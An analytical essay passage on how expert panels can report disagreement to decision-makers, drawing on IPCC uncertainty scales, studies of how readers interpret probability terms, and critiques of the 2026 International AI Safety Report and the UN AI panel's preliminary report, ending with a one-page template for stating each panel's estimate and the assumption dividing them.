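| Format | What it preserves | What it hides | How readers misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sentence: "Harm is unlikely but possible" | What everyone will sign | That the panels differ at all | They quote it as proof that the question is settled |
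| Range: "2% to 20%" | How far apart the answers are | That nobody holds the middle, and why | They take the midpoint, or whichever end suits them |
| Calibrated term: "Unlikely", defined as 0–33% | A rough size, comparable across a long report | Which side of an 8% threshold the chance falls on | They read the word in its everyday sense |
| Separate statements by each panel | Each side's reasoning | How many experts hold each view, and where the sides agree | They pick the side they like, or assume that both have equal support |
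| Table of assumptions: "25% if X holds, 1% if not" | The link between each answer and its premise | Premises that nobody disputes | They choose the premise that gives the answer they want |

A consensus sentence is the easiest to get approved, but wording that both panels would accept, such as "unlikely but possible", doesn't help the decision-maker decide whether to buy the precaution. A range is more informative, but she may read it as a margin of error around a best guess of 11%, when neither panel's estimate is close to that. The writer can avoid this by giving the two estimates separately and saying which panel gave each.

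The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee names each member who voted against a decision in its announcement and gives the action that member preferred. Four times a year, it also publishes a chart with one unnamed dot for each participant's forecast of interest rates. The chart shows the full spread of forecasts, but participants each base their forecast on the policy they think is right, so a reader can't tell whether two distant dots reflect different views of the economy or of what the committee should do.

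A table of assumptions takes the most work because someone has to identify the assumptions first. Manski and Nagin's layered analysis of the Utah court records produced a five-row table. A table with forty rows would probably make the assumption that matters hard to find.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's climate reports use the best-known vocabulary for uncertainty. IPCC authors look for reasoned agreement over repeated meetings rather than voting, according to Bommasani (2025) in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may set out alternative interpretations.

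The IPCC's 2010 guidance gives authors two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is (low, medium or high). Likelihood is for findings that authors can quantify, and its main terms have fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
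| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, Panel A thinks the harm is very unlikely and Panel B thinks it is unlikely. Because the bands overlap, "unlikely" is correct for both. Even "very unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of the decision-maker's 8% threshold. The terms help a reader compare hundreds of findings, but they are too coarse when a decision depends on a specific probability.

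The confidence scale also loses information. "Medium confidence" can mean that many good studies contradict one another or that a few weak ones agree. In the first case, the next step is to find the assumption that divides the studies, while in the second it is to do more research. The guidance lets authors report evidence and agreement separately, as in "robust evidence, low agreement", and a decision-maker should prefer that form. Bommasani treats the standard terms as an honest way to reflect disagreement, but this seems true only when authors report the level of agreement, because a likelihood term is a single answer from the whole group.

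### How readers interpret the words

In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities its authors had in mind. Their estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions did not eliminate these errors. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. Michael Smithson and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that readers misjudged "very unlikely" by more than "very likely", and differed more about what it meant.

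In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pull towards 50% appeared throughout. When they printed the probability range beside each term, readers' answers moved closer to the intended ones and distinguished better between the terms.

In a 2019 experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people to interpret the probability terms that US intelligence agencies use, each of which is officially defined as a range of probabilities. When people saw no definitions, 32% of answers matched the official meaning, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after each term. Linking to a table of definitions, or showing the definition when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

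These tests are fairly lenient, since a reader with the range in front of her could copy a number from it, yet a third of the answers were still wrong. They also measure whether readers understand what the writer meant, not whether they make better decisions. But the direction of the error matters for rare dangers. If the decision-maker hears "very unlikely" and thinks of 15%, she will buy a precaution that Panel A, which puts the risk at 2%, would advise against. The writer should therefore print a panel's number whenever it has one.

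### What the consensus range left out

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in "The Limits of Consensus" (*Science*, 2007) that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty about climate change at least as much as another statement of agreement. Consensus focuses attention on the expected outcome, so policymakers may overlook extreme outcomes that the experts couldn't agree on.

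One of their examples was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. This range left out any future speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it well. The 2001 report's range had extended to 88 centimetres. A reader who compared the two reports might have concluded that the danger had shrunk, although much of the difference came from changes in the treatment of uncertainty.

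The IPCC disclosed the omission in its 2007 summary, which warned that larger rises were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit. The summary also estimated that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in step with temperature. A planner who saw only the range would have missed these caveats, which were on the same page.

The IPCC later addressed this criticism more directly. Its 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and warns them that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The 2021 report gives a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It adds that a rise approaching two metres cannot be ruled out, and labels this "low confidence". Someone choosing a site for a power station therefore has reason to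 ask about the two-metre rise, even though the likely range is enough for planning a beach car park.

### Does admitting disagreement cost trust?

Officials who leave out disagreement may fear that reporting it would make people trust them less. The evidence supports this fear more for disagreement than for other kinds of uncertainty.

In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed, trusted the figure and its source only slightly less than readers who saw the figure alone. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. However, the experiments covered imprecise measurements, not disagreement among experts. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed studies of how people respond to scientific uncertainty the same year.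 They found that error ranges usually had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists usually had negative effects.

How readers explain the disagreement may also matter. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked members of the US public why experts differ on 56 forecasts. People with less education, or who felt they knew little about a topic, tended to blame incompetence, while those who felt they knew more tended to blame bias. The most educated more often said that the subject was complex or random. Few of these people would have known the actual reason, so a writer who names the assumption that divides the experts at least gives readers another explanation. This might plausibly restore trust, but these studies did not test it.

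Most of this research covers the general public, who have less reason to read carefully than a minister with a decision to make. A loss of trust may also be appropriate. If two competent panels' estimates differ by a factor of ten, a reader has good reason to trust either panel slightly less.

### The International AI Safety Report

Two official reports on AI from 2026 show how far these lessons have spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, has more than 100 contributors, including an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Bommasani describes the previous edition as primarily a synthesis of evidence, which is different from finding out what experts collectively believe.

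The 2026 edition nevertheless includes a table headed "Most experts agree". Its contributors list tasks that general-purpose AI can perform, such as debugging code for narrow, well-defined tasks, and others that it can't, such as carrying out multi-day projects independently. The table doesn't give the number of experts or how they were asked, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The evidence also stops at December 2025, and people who quote the sentence may leave out that date. By July, the UN's panel on AI had written that, if recent trends continued, agents would soon complete software tasks that take people days or weeks.

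The contributors acknowledge a disagreement about jobs. Some economists expect new jobs to offset those that AI eliminates, and others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The summary does not name either group or give its size, but a careful reader can infer that the two probably disagree mainly about whether new kinds of work will appear quickly enough.

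The contributors handle future capabilities better. They present four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. They also separate risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks inferred from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. This shows readers where assumptions probably matter most. Computer Weekly quotes the text as attributing the uncertainty about AI's effects to "unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions and varied institutional responses". The contributors could have listed what different experts assume about each of these. The introduction acknowledges that the contributors "differ on some points", but doesn't list those points.

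### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) in 2025, and its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Standard reports that they plan a fuller one for 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that, in the press release, the panel recognised that governments face rapidly changing and often conflicting evidence. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, so its report can fairly be judged on how well it does both.

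The panel reported disagreement best on economics. It wrote that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten, mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks will appear. But it did not match each forecast to its assumptions, and the forecasts measure different things. In a conservative estimate, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In others, it raises total output by 5% to 7%, and in one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply.

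The panel then cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. The main text puts AI's contribution to US productivity growth at about 1.2% a year by 2030. The conservative estimate of less than 1% over ten years is less than 0.1% a year, so the survey's figure would be more than twelve times as large. But a footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, most of which might happen without AI. A minister can't tell from this passage whether the experts differ by a factor of twelve or by much less.

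According to the same footnote, most of the variation in the survey's answers remained when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress. The panel concludes that the experts mainly disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI, not about whether it will advance. An official deciding between retraining schemes and research on AI capabilities would want to read that on the first page.

The panel reports that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is one possible explanation, but it assumes the studies are comparable. The US figure covers only the youngest workers, and the panel doesn't say whether the Danish data report that age group separately. Elsewhere the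 panel writes, more cautiously, that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the labour market.

The treatment of AI's future is weaker. One chapter's main takeaway is that the field is advancing towards "self-improving systems". The chapter gives no dates or probabilities and mentions no dissent, although published forecasts of such milestones differ by decades. The panel uses "likely" without defining it. On elections, it writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this, but it does not identify either side.

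Even the report's numerical ranges can mislead. According to the summary, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This range seems to come mostly from which years one counts, though it looks like a margin of error. A chart later in the report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months for the period before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. A tenfold increase would take about 22 months at the earlier rate and 15 at the later one, and a forecaster has to choose between them.

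The summary also drops some conditions. It says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter gives the figure as roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. Many ministers will read only the summary, so they would not learn that the figure covers only the United States.

The panel's disclaimer says that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The United Nations web page on the report presents the findings with more certainty, quoting the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, who calls the realities the report describes "independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

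A reader can tell that economists disagree and roughly about what, and she can follow the references to individual forecasts. But she can't tell which of the 40 members are more worried about losing control of AI, what those members assume that the others don't, or whether anyone objected to a particular finding.

She should also be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel also repeatedly cites the safety report's 2026 edition, including for the "evidence dilemma" that both describe, in which policymakers risk acting wrongly if they act early and too late if they wait for evidence. Where the panel relies on the earlier report, its agreement adds little further evidence.

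### What panel members have said since

When the UN report came out, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). This is another statement that nearly everyone can agree with, whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 30%.

On 21 September, several members spoke at an event in New York. A former employee of the AI company Anthropic had recently warned that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, criticised a debate that treats AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about. Both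 objected mostly to the tone, and a listener could not have inferred how likely either thought such a catastrophe was.

Bengio more usefully distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. In its full report, the panel could label each claim about risk as known or extrapolated. For each extrapolation, it could then state the assumption behind it and why some members reject it.

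Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This is one outlet's investigation, and such ties would not show that any finding is wrong. But when a panel publishes only its collective view, readers can't check whether the members with ties lean one way. The list of members at the front of the UN report gives their countries but not their employers.

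Bengio was also one of about 400 scientists from 34 countries who called on 13 October for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but its members serve in a personal capacity, so his advocacy seems compatible with his role as co-chair. Readers may still find it hard to separate his recommendation from the panel's findings, which is another reason to publish the assumptions behind each finding.

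The full report may arrive while governments are already negotiating. The Times of Israel reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

### A one-page template

The facilitator who ran the panels' exchange can fill in a page like this one. Each panel should check the entries about its own view before the decision-maker sees them.

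| | |
|---|---|
| **Question** | What is the chance that the harm occurs at this site by the end of next year, if nobody takes the precaution? |
| **Panel A's answer** | 2% |
| **Panel B's answer** | 20% |
| **Assumption that separates them** | X: this site has the same hidden fault as the past case that ended in harm. Panel A puts the chance of X at 4%, Panel B at 79%. |
| **What both panels assume** | The chance of harm is 25% if X holds and 1% if it does not. Nobody has tested the 1%. |
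| **Evidence that would settle it** | An inspection for the fault that is right at least 91% of the time |
| **Effect on the decision** | The precaution costs 8 and the harm would cost 100, so it is worth buying above 8%. If the inspection finds the fault, both panels would buy. If it does not, both would go without. |
| **If there is no time to inspect** | Buy, unless Panel B deserves less than a third of the weight. |

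The report should state how reliable the inspection is, because weaker evidence might not settle the disagreement. If the inspection is right 80% of the time, Panel A would still put the chance of harm below 5% after a positive result and go without the precaution, while Panel B would still put it at about 13% after a negative result and buy the precaution. The decision-maker might still pay for that inspection. If she trusts the panels equally, a positive result would raise her own estimate from 11% to 19% and a negative one would lower it to about 5%, so the result would determine whether she buys the precaution even though the panels still disagreed.

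When the panels differ on several assumptions, the page needs to include only those that could move an answer across the threshold, and the rest can go in an annex. If the panels could not find the assumption that divides them, the facilitator should write "not found" in that row, because an empty row might suggest that nobody had looked.
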